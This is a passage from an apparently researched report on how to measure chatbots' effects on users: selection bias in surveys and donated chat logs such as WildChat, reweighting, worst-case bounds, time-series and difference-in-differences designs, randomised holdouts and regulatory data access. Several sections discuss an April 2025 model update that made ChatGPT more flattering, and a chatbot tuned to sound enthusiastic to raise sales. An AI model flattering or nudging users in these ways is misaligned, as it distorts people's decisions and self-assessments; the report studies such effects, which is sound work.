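| Heavy and lonely | 40 | 20 |
| Heavy, not lonely | 160 | 80 |
| Light and lonely | 160 | 80 |
| Light, not lonely | 640 | 64 |

Among respondents, 20% of heavy users are lonely (20 of 100), compared with 56% of light users (80 of 144). Light users who aren't lonely mostly ignored the survey, which is the only reason heavy use appears to protect people from loneliness.

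The result would reverse if people responded for different reasons. If half of the lonely heavy users responded, and a tenth of everyone else, 56% of the heavy users in the sample would be lonely, compared with 20% of the light users, and heavy use would seem to make people lonely.

Selection creates no false link between heavy use and loneliness if each trait multiplies the chance of responding by a fixed amount. For instance, if heavy use tripled the chance of responding and loneliness doubled it, a third of both heavy and light users in the sample would be lonely. The survey would overstate loneliness but correctly show no difference between the two groups. Researchers who see only the respondents can't tell which of these situations they are in.

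In the Character.AI study, well-being and intensity of use both predicted who donated their chats. Any link between the two among donors could therefore come partly from who chose to donate.

### WildChat

Many outside researchers use WildChat, the public collection of conversations that the outside teams in Anthropic's pilot used to test their questions. According to *WildChat* (2024), researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, collected the chats by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Users needed no account, but they had to agree twice that the institute could record and publish their chats. The first release contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and a later release, WildChat-4.8M, extends to July 2025.

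In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) used WildChat to test whether new versions of GPT narrow the range of ideas that users express. They describe the data as "without self-selection bias".

WildChat users consented before they typed anything, so they could not share only the chats that went well. In ShareGPT, which *Trust No Bot* (2024) compares with WildChat, users chose which chats to share after having them. Researchers who compare the same site before and after some date also don't need its users to be typical, as long as the mix of users stays the same.

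But the site's users selected themselves. The Allen Institute for AI acknowledges that the site mainly attracted developers and others connected to IT, and that anonymity may have encouraged conversations that people would avoid on a service with accounts. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) suggest in *AI Fiction in the Wild* that users may also have come because they had little money, lived where ChatGPT is banned or wanted to test the model's limits. People who didn't want conversations about private matters, such as a family quarrel, to be published would have used another service.

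A few users also dominate the data. Gupta and colleagues found that 34% of the English conversations in the first release asked for fiction, such as stories, role-play or erotica. When they counted only one conversation per user, the share fell to 7.1%.

Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with Copilot. Among people who had used each service on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot, and programming made up 14.5% in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot. WildChat's users resembled Copilot's most active users more than its occasional ones. WildChat also contains many automated requests, in which a program repeatedly sends the same template, for instance to translate text. Copilot isn't a neutral standard either, because it is part of a search engine, which people open to look things up.

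Qiu and colleagues are therefore right that users did not choose which conversations to share, but wrong if they mean that the users were not a self-selected group. They assume that WildChat resembles GPT use in general, which is hard to defend given the comparison with Copilot. Later in the paper, they treat users' self-selection as a confounder and try to control for it.

Datasets are also filtered after collection. According to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), the public version of WildChat-4.8M excludes conversations flagged as toxic, which made up 17% of the English conversations Gupta and colleagues studied. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) also removed explicit and adversarial chats before drawing its sample. These exclusions suit some questions, but a study of harm would lose some of its most relevant cases.

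### Donated logs and company logs

People who donate chat logs usually start by exporting their own data. ChatGPT has an export function, and European data-protection law gives people a right to obtain the data a company holds about them. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), researchers paid people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories. A script on each person's computer removed names and email addresses before upload.

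| | Company logs | Donated logs |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All users of one product, for as long as the company keeps the data | A few hundred volunteers in most studies, often with their full histories |
| Consent | Usually general terms of service | Explicit agreement to a particular study |
| Outside scrutiny | Outsiders see what the company releases | Independent researchers hold the chats, but can seldom publish them |

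Donated logs are far too few to measure rare harms, but researchers can link them to information about donors' lives outside the chat. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) surveyed donors about themselves and their reasons for using ChatGPT. Researchers could ask the same people about their opinions or friendships months later. Companies can also survey their users, as OpenAI did, but they decide which questions to ask and which answers to publish.

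Explicit consent has limits too. The form described in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) told participants that the researchers could not delete a donated history on request, because they kept no link between the person and the data. This protection against identification also kept donors from withdrawing their data. Zhang and colleagues let donors delete sensitive passages before uploading, which respects their wishes but may remove the conversations that matter most. In all these collections, other people who appear in the chats, such as the brother in the dispute over the will, have not consented.

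Outside researchers can find patterns that companies leave out of their reports. Gupta and colleagues point out that recent reports by OpenAI and Anthropic on how people use their assistants do not mention erotic content, although 10% of the English WildChat conversations were sexually explicit. The companies may have counted such chats under a broader heading, and WildChat probably attracts more of them, but outsiders cannot check either explanation. Publishing chats can also expose users' personal details, some of which researchers later found in WildChat after its automated filters had missed them.

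### Weighting

If researchers know the makeup of the population, they can give more weight to people the sample underrepresents. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are under 30, but 80% of survey respondents are. If 10% of the younger respondents and 2% of the older ones report a problem, the raw rate is 8.4% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2%) and the weighted rate is 6% (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2%).

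Reweighting by age works only if the people who responded in each age group resemble those who didn't. If young people who were harmed have left the product, reweighting the remaining young people won't correct for their absence. Outsiders also usually lack the information that a company has about its whole user base, and WildChat records no ages or incomes.

Zhang and colleagues used a *Heckman selection model*, which estimates who donates and uses that estimate to correct the main analysis. It works best when researchers know of something that affects whether people donate but not the outcome. Zhang and colleagues predicted donation from age, gender, relationship status and time on the app, most of which could plausibly affect well-being directly. They left out well-being and self-disclosure, which their own comparison had linked to donating.

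*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* proposes a correction for ratings and tests it on simulated users. The simulated users gave feedback on about 17% of interactions, far more than real users do. The simulation also assumed that ratings are accurate whenever people leave them, which is doubtful for flattering answers.

### Bounds on the worst case

The economist Charles Manski developed an approach that makes no assumption about the missing people. If a share R of people respond and a share p of those show some pattern, the true share for everyone lies between two extremes:

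R × p ≤ true share ≤ R × p + (1 − R)

Among the 237 people who donated Character.AI chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation seeking companionship. Only 21% of the survey's 1,131 participants donated, so the true share among all participants could be anywhere from 19%, if none of the non-donors had such a conversation, to 99%, if all of them did. The width of this range equals the share of participants who didn't donate, regardless of how many people take part.

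Extra assumptions can narrow the range of possible harm rates. In the earlier example, 10 of the 710 remaining users had been harmed and 290 users had left, so the harm rate among all 1,000 users is between 1% and 30%. If people who left were at least as likely to have been harmed as those who stayed, the lower bound rises to 1.4%.

Surveying users who left would help far more than surveying more of those who stayed. If the company contacted 100 leavers at random and all replied, about 10 would report harm, and the combined estimate would be close to the true 4%. Surveying another 10,000 remaining users would still give 1.4%. In practice many leavers would not reply, but the company could apply the same bounds to the smaller share of users whose answers are missing.

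### Comparing providers

Sharma and colleagues published their classification prompts so that other companies could run them on their own logs. Using the same prompts removes one source of difference between providers, but the users still differ. Suppose 0.5% of coding chats and 5% of personal chats are worrying on each of two services. If 20% of chats are personal on one service and 80% on the other, and the rest are coding chats, their overall rates will be 1.4% and 4.1%, even though the assistants behave identically.

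Comparing the services topic by topic would remove that gap if people who bring personal problems to one service resemble those who bring them to the other. Researchers can separate differences between models from differences between their users by sending the same messages to every model, as Klem and Peters did with Reddit posts. This is harder for long conversations, because a user's later messages respond to what the original model wrote.

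The same prompt may also measure different things on different services. Hicke and Tomlinson used the same prompts on Copilot and WildChat, including one for judging whether users had completed their task. Two people who checked a sample agreed only 62% of the time. In WildChat, many of the chats that the model marked as incomplete came from users who had no task and had typed something like "Hi". A service that people open for small talk would score badly on this measure however well it answered them.

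## Model updates and randomised rollouts as tests of cause

The company decides when to replace an assistant's model, whereas users decide how much they use it and whether they rate it or answer surveys about it. An update reaches lonely and contented users in the same week, so a change that follows it cannot easily be explained by the kind of person who uses AI. Researchers can therefore treat the update as a natural experiment, which removes much of the confounding between heavy and light users. Other events at the same time could still have caused the change.

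### Three designs and their assumptions

An *interrupted time series* is one series of measurements, such as the daily share of users who mention quitting a job, with a known date T on which something changed. Researchers fit a line with a possible break at T:

Yₜ = a + bt + cAₜ + d(t − T)Aₜ + eₜ

Aₜ is 0 before the change and 1 after it, so b is the old trend, c is the immediate jump, d is the change in slope and eₜ is random variation. The key assumption is that the old trend would have continued without the change. Exams, a news story or an influx of people curious about the new model could each make it false.

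*Difference-in-differences* adds a comparison group that did not get the update and subtracts that group's change in outcomes from the updated group's change over the same period. The two groups can start at different levels. The key assumption, *parallel trends*, is that without the update both groups' outcomes would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can check whether the outcomes moved together before the update, but not whether they would have kept doing so.

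*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) shows why the comparison group matters. The platform offered an AI writing tool in some countries and not in others. Around when testing began, the trend in petitions' outcomes seemed to turn upwards in the countries with the tool, but it also turned upwards in those without it. An analyst who had data only from the countries with the tool might have credited it with a change that was happening anyway.

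A *regression kink* design looks for a bend in a trend. Economists use it for rules such as an unemployment benefit that rises with past pay up to a cap. People who earned slightly more or less than the cap are much alike, so a sudden bend at the cap in the relationship between past pay and time unemployed suggests that the benefit affects how long people stay unemployed. The key assumption is that everything else that matters changes smoothly through the cap. With time instead of pay on the horizontal axis, the design is nearly an interrupted time series without the jump. The assumption is then harder to believe, because thousands of people earn close to the cap but each date occurs only once.

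### Did new GPT versions narrow what users talk about?

Qiu and colleagues used the kink design to test a theory about how AI could entrench opinions. Companies train models on what people write, people take opinions from the models, and the next models learn from those people. Each side mistakes its own view, repeated back to it, for independent evidence. In their mathematical version, one AI exchanges opinions with N − 1 people. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁, each person gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂, and everyone gives their own evidence a weight of 1. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the group becomes confident of a wrong answer. With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough. Real people also check facts, and the researchers leave open how much that would counteract the loop.

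If the theory is right, the range of ideas in users' messages should shrink faster after a model version trained on newer human data replaces an older one. Qiu and colleagues looked for this in WildChat, using 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over a year. A language model listed the concepts in each conversation, and a clustering program arranged about 5.4 million of them in a tree, with broad themes near the root and specific concepts at the tips. The main analysis excluded 97,809 conversations that looked automated and used the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

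Their measure, *lineage diversity*, depends on how far apart two randomly drawn concepts are in the tree:

D = (log |T| − log E[|T| / |T(u,v)|]) / log |T|

|T| is the number of concepts in the tree, and |T(u,v)| is the number in the smallest branch that contains both concepts u and v. Suppose the tree has 10,000 concepts. If every pair meets only at the root, the ratio |T|/|T(u,v)| is always 1 and D is 1. If every pair shares a branch of 100 concepts, the ratio is 100 and D is 0.5. If the messages repeat a single concept, D is 0.

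The measure is very sensitive to repetition because it averages the ratios before taking the logarithm. If one concept made up a tenth of all mentions and the rest were unrelated, 1% of pairs would be identical. The average ratio would be about 101, and D would fall from 1 to 0.5. A single news story, or a few of the heavy users who dominate WildChat, could therefore change D a lot.

The trend in value-laden diversity turned downwards at all three version changes with enough data, two for GPT-3.5 Turbo and one for GPT-4 (p < 0.05 each). Five alternative measures mostly agreed, but at the later GPT-3.5 change only one of them fell significantly, and another rose (p = 0.06). Over the whole year, value-laden diversity fell in GPT-4 conversations and rose in GPT-3.5 ones.

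A change in who was using the site could also produce such bends, so the researchers repeated the analysis within the most active 1% of users. They estimated how a user's diversity changed with each version update, adjusting for the user's identity, the date, the language, the length of conversations and other factors. All six estimates were negative, and two were significant.

| Measure of diversity | Concepts included | p-value |
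|---|---|---|
| Lineage diversity (main measure) | Value-laden | 0.070 |
| Lineage diversity | All | 0.495 |
| Lineage diversity | All, without templated messages | 0.353 |
| Depth in the tree | Value-laden | 0.983 |
| Spread across topics (entropy) | Value-laden | 0.035 |
| Overlap between conversations (Jaccard distance) | Value-laden | 0.030 |

All six measures come from the same users' messages, so six negative signs are weaker support than six independent results would be. With six tests, a strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.008, and none of the measures met that threshold. Qiu and colleagues also call the two measures that were significant without correction secondary, because they ignore the structure of the tree.

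The researchers concede much of this. They call the results early-stage evidence, say they have not ruled out every confounder that changes over time, and admit they don't know why diversity dropped. They treat falling diversity only as an early sign of the entrenchment they worry about. They argue that rival companies' releases did not coincide with these updates, but that addresses only one source of sudden change.

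Even a real effect of the updates would not confirm the theory. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides its training on newer human data, and it may attract different requests. The range of topics in people's messages can also narrow while their opinions stay the same.

Switches between models that users choose themselves are a weaker test of cause. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examines WildChat users who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and describes the switch as a naturally occurring intervention "determined by users". Users may try a more capable model because they have a harder task, so their messages could change even if the model had no effect on them.

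### Online communities and the release of GPT-5

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it after users objected. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) studied the reaction on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community of more than 75,000 people interested in romantic relationships with chatbots. They scored 41,867 posts and comments for *valence* (how positive the words are) and *dominance* (how much control they convey). They then fitted an interrupted time series model with a break at the release on 7 August.

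The immediate change was small, but the trends in valence and dominance reversed. Valence had been rising by 0.00017 points a day and then fell by 0.00033 a day, fast enough to cancel 100 days of gains in about 52 days. Dominance had been rising slightly and also began to fall. Posts sharing creative prompts and images became much rarer, while posts about platform changes kept increasing.

Part of the reversal could come from how the researchers collected posts. Reddit returns at most 1,000 posts per query, so between October and December 2025 they took the highest-scoring posts and the newest ones, then added others by the same users. The newest posts all come from the end of the period, while the sample for earlier months depends more on highly upvoted posts. If popular posts are more cheerful than ordinary ones, valence would appear to fall towards the end even if GPT-5 had no effect.

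Later changes also affect the second slope. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), the head of ChatGPT confirmed in late September that the system could switch models mid-conversation when the subject was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. Fitting one line to everything after 7 August counts the reaction to that change as an effect of GPT-5.

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) compared Reddit discussion before and after several releases and found that GPT-5 had the worst reception of any OpenAI model it covered, while GPT-5.1 brought a partial recovery. The recovery makes it less likely that the fall after GPT-5 was just part of a slow decline in the community's mood.

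These studies are good evidence that updates upset some users, but weak evidence of what the earlier model had done to those users' beliefs. The interviews come closer to showing this. Lee and colleagues interviewed 13 people with AI companions, and a few of the people they studied credited a companion with major changes in belief, such as leaving a religion. But these are self-reports, and those who left may have been about to do so anyway.

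Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, tested whether trends in 137,154 posts on the largest ChatGPT forum changed at 12 major releases. Posts about using ChatGPT as therapy, and about feeling attached to it, began rising around GPT-4o's release in May 2024. The researchers say they are not making a formal causal claim. Their method allowed trends to change only at release dates, so a rise that began a few weeks later for another reason would still appear to start at a release. ChatGPT's memory feature had also launched the month before. In addition, what people choose to post about can change faster than what they do.

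### The April 2025 update as a test case

No published study appears to have estimated how the withdrawn GPT-4o update affected its users. One advantage for such a study is that users could not prepare for the update, because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. By contrast, OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so attached users could have moved elsewhere or had more emotional conversations before that date.

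The main difficulty is that the update reached all ChatGPT users within two days and lasted about four, which leaves few people to compare them with.

| Possible comparison group | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People who kept the old version in OpenAI's A/B test before launch | Chance decided who they were | The test was small, and they got the update at launch |
| People who received the update last | Same product and same week | They were unexposed for two days at most, and the order may not have been random |
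| People who used other models in ChatGPT | Same product, with little or no exposure | They chose those models |
| Users of a rival assistant | No exposure | They may differ in many ways, and another company would have to share data |

The A/B test is the best of these. OpenAI could compare the two groups during the test on outcomes other than ratings, then check whether any difference lasted after launch, when both groups had the same model.

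Researchers should measure the outcome from what users write or later report. A classifier that read both sides of a conversation would flag more chats if a new model flattered people more, even if nobody behaved differently. A suitable outcome would be the share of users who say they have taken a drastic step, such as quitting a job, cutting off a relative or stopping a medicine. Researchers could survey these users some weeks later to find out whether they regretted it.

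The data would need to link conversations to accounts, record which model wrote each reply and go back several weeks. They would need to go back that far partly because the update was fully live from Friday to Monday. If people discuss personal matters more at weekends, comparing those days with the preceding weekdays would exaggerate the update's effect.

Suppose researchers find these rates of worrying conversations, where each person contributes one randomly chosen conversation per period:

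| | Before | During the update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed users | 2.0% | 2.6% | +0.6 points |
| Comparison group | 2.0% | 2.2% | +0.2 points |

The estimated effect is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points. This is correct only if the exposed users' scores would also have risen by 0.2 points without the update. If those users confide more at weekends and their scores would have risen by 0.4 anyway, the true effect is 0.2. The estimate would be too low if some of the comparison group had also used the new model. If a quarter of them had, a measured difference of 0.4 would correspond to a true effect of about 0.53.

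A randomised trial needs about 21,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 2.0% and 2.4% at the usual 5% significance level. Difference-in-differences uses four percentages, each with its own random error, so it would need about 42,000 people in each group and period if the samples were independent. OpenAI could easily supply that many. With 10 million people per group and period, the margin of error would be only about 0.02 percentage points, so a bias of 0.1 percentage points from unequal trends would look highly significant.

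The rollback provides a second test. If the update caused the rise by temporarily changing how people talked to the chatbot, the exposed users' rate should fall back towards the comparison group's after the old model returned. The rate might not fall if the update changed users' beliefs lastingly, so the absence of a fall would not rule out the update as the cause.

A null result on decisions would not be surprising. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that chatbots made more sycophantic than every commercial model in the comparison did not polarise people's choices. The sycophancy trials described earlier found larger effects on how right people felt they were. Anyone analysing the April episode would have to decide beforehand which kind of outcome counted, or risk picking whichever one changed.

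### Holdouts and staggered releases

Companies can avoid most of these problems by planning a *randomised holdout* before an update, so that chance decides who keeps the old version when everyone else gets the new one. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes one at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, with 5,940 new customer service agents. The treatment group had an AI assistant from 23 January to 19 February 2024, while the others worked without it. The company gave it to everyone the next day.

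A company could keep 1% of its consumer chatbot's users on last year's model for six months and survey both groups. This would reveal the gradual changes that successive A/B tests miss. It could also detect a slight nudge that the new model gave every user, provided the old model lacked it. It would not detect a slant that both models shared, because it compares two models rather than AI use with no AI use.

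The choice of outcome matters as much here as it did in April. *Persuasive or Neutral?* (2025) reports a live test in which a travel-planning start-up gave 282 users a chatbot instructed to sound enthusiastic, instructed to sound neutral, or given no instructions about tone. Users of the enthusiastic version wrote longer prompts, and both groups with a set tone bought more subscriptions than the group without one. Purchases are a better sign of influence than ratings because they show what people did. But the groups averaged fewer than 100 people, so the results are fragile, and a subscription may or may not be in the buyer's interest.

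A randomised experiment measures the effect of being given a particular chatbot, not the effect of how the conversation then goes, which users partly decide. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine a therapist and an internet troll who are both randomly assigned to a rude chatbot. The therapist calms the exchange down, while the troll insults the chatbot and the conversation gets nastier. Comparing the rudest conversations with the mildest would bring confounding back, because the users influenced how rude their conversations became.

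A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know the effect of giving it to users. Finding out whether flattery itself changes minds requires further assumptions or an experiment that randomises individual messages.

A *staggered release* gives everyone the new version eventually, but in random order. If OpenAI had sent the April update to a different random tenth of users each day starting on Thursday, 40% would have had it by Sunday, and the remaining 60% could have served as a comparison group. The comparison ends when the last group gets the update, so this method works best for effects that appear quickly.

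Companies often stagger releases by country instead, so researchers have to go back to difference-in-differences. OpenAI recently began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 European countries, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's note *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. OpenAI says the advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Researchers could test whether users' purchases or opinions changed more in those countries than in countries without the advertisements, but they would have to assume that both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Another problem arose in the petition study, where the platform had been running A/B tests for about six months before the full launch, so the "before" period already included some use of the tool.

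### Encouraging people to start or stop

Researchers can't force people to use a chatbot, but they can randomly choose whom to encourage. Suppose half the residents in the bypass town get a leaflet suggesting that they ask a chatbot about the road. Of those who get it, 30% ask, compared with 10% of the others, and their average support ends up 1 point higher. The leaflet changed what only 20% of them did, so the chatbot's average effect on those people was

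1 / (0.30 − 0.10) = 5 points

This holds if the leaflet affects support only by getting people to use the chatbot and puts nobody off using it. The method measures the effect on people who use the chatbot because of the leaflet, who may differ from those who would have used it anyway.

Researchers can also randomly take AI away from people who already use it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT mostly for productivity.

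The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.028). They also reported more social support and saw more people in person, while their working hours did not change significantly. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI. Abstaining had no significant effect on their emotional state. Two weeks after the abstinence period ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered the follow-up.

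This is stronger evidence than the association between usage and loneliness in the 28-day ChatGPT trial, because participants were chosen at random to stop. The reduction was larger among people who had held an account for longer, but it was unrelated to how many minutes a day they said they used AI. That is a problem for studies that measure exposure in daily minutes.

The result is still fragile because 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the others. If the least lonely people in the one-day group were the most likely to drop out, those who remained would be lonelier on average than the full group. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to allow for this and got similar estimates, but reweighting corrects only for differences they measured.

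Participants also knew which group they were in, and the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus for complying while the others got $5.71. The researchers accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to it. The effect was a third of the size they had planned the trial to detect, and estimates that only just reach significance tend to be too high.

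About 81% of those in the 14-day group who finished the trial had stuck to the ban. If the ban had no effect on the others, its effect on those who complied was closer to 0.12. A similar trial could measure political or moral opinions by adding questions to the surveys, although people who stop using a chatbot may not return to the opinions they held before they started using it.

Trials that supply a chatbot have the opposite problem, because participants can keep using others. *Tailored to you* asked participants how often they used AI elsewhere and reran its analyses with their answers included. Only four of 71 estimates moved across a significance threshold, and none of the effects of the experimental conditions crossed the 5% threshold. This is reassuring about that trial, but the check relies on participants' own reports.

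### Experiments that outsiders can run

The browser extension in the abstinence trial only blocked services. Other extensions can change what people see, so researchers can run randomised experiments on a product without its owner's help. Academics developed this method on social media. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide, describes an extension that reads incoming posts, reorders or edits them, and displays the changed feed. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) used an extension on X to show some users more partisan hostility and others less.

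*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2026) did this on a larger scale, with a separate random group for each of several alternative feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. According to the supplementary materials, 17,095 people installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 5,294 still had it the following January. If an altered feed annoys people into uninstalling, the remaining groups are no longer comparable.

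Qiu and colleagues suggest the same approach for chatbots. An extension could pass each reply through a second model that removes flattery for half the participants, and researchers could then survey everyone for months. The study would use real conversations on subjects that the participants chose.

Chatbot replies are harder to alter with a browser extension than feeds are. The company's server would still hold the original, flattering reply, so the chatbot would continue the conversation as if the user had read it. Rewriting would also delay each answer. The extension can't change replies in a phone app, so participants who prefer the unedited chatbot could switch to their phones. Participants would also have to install software that reads their conversations, which people with the most private problems may refuse to do.

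### Consent, ethics and legal access

The participants in the abstinence trial gave informed consent, and Stanford's ethics board approved the study. Companies usually run A/B tests under their general terms of service, without asking users about each one. Telling people exactly what a test changes could spoil it, since users who know they have the flattering version may discount its praise. As a compromise, companies could ask people in advance to join a panel whose members may be randomly assigned different versions, and tell them afterwards what changed. OpenAI has said it will sometimes invite volunteers to try models early, and it could randomise within that group, though the results might not apply to users who don't volunteer.

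An ordinary release is an intervention that users did not agree to, so it is open to the same objection that some people make to holdouts, that they treat users as experimental subjects. A release also exposes everyone, which leaves no comparison group. In April 2025, all users had the flattering model for about four days. Giving it to a random 10% of users for a month would have caused less exposure overall, an average of three days per user, and produced much better evidence.

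That plan would also have concentrated any harm on one-tenth of users for 30 days. The plan would be defensible only if the company did not expect harm, watched for it and could stop early. If the company suspects that a model is too flattering, it should test a less flattering one against it. Minors and people in crisis need stronger protection, and nobody can ask consent from the partners and relatives whom bad advice harms.

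Companies have little commercial reason to publish experiments showing that their products change people for the worse, so outside access to this evidence depends heavily on what regulators can demand. On 31 August 2026, the EU classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI must now assess risks to society each year, including to mental wellbeing and elections (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). It must also reduce those risks, pay for independent audits and share data with regulators and vetted researchers.

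According to Slaughter and May, researchers' requests for access must be proportionate, and access is limited to protect confidentiality and trade secrets. The firm also expects frequent model updates to make the risk assessments harder than for older kinds of platform, with little guidance available.

It is also unclear how much of the product the law covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and that search is only part of how people use ChatGPT. A man who asks ChatGPT whether to leave his wife may not be using search. If regulators read the designation narrowly, it could exclude the conversations most relevant to influence.

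Vetted researchers can use the Act to request data that a company already holds, but not to make it run an experiment. The most useful request would therefore be for records of experiments that OpenAI has already run, showing which users received which version, when, and what they did afterwards. For the April update, that would include the A/B test, which had a randomly assigned comparison group.
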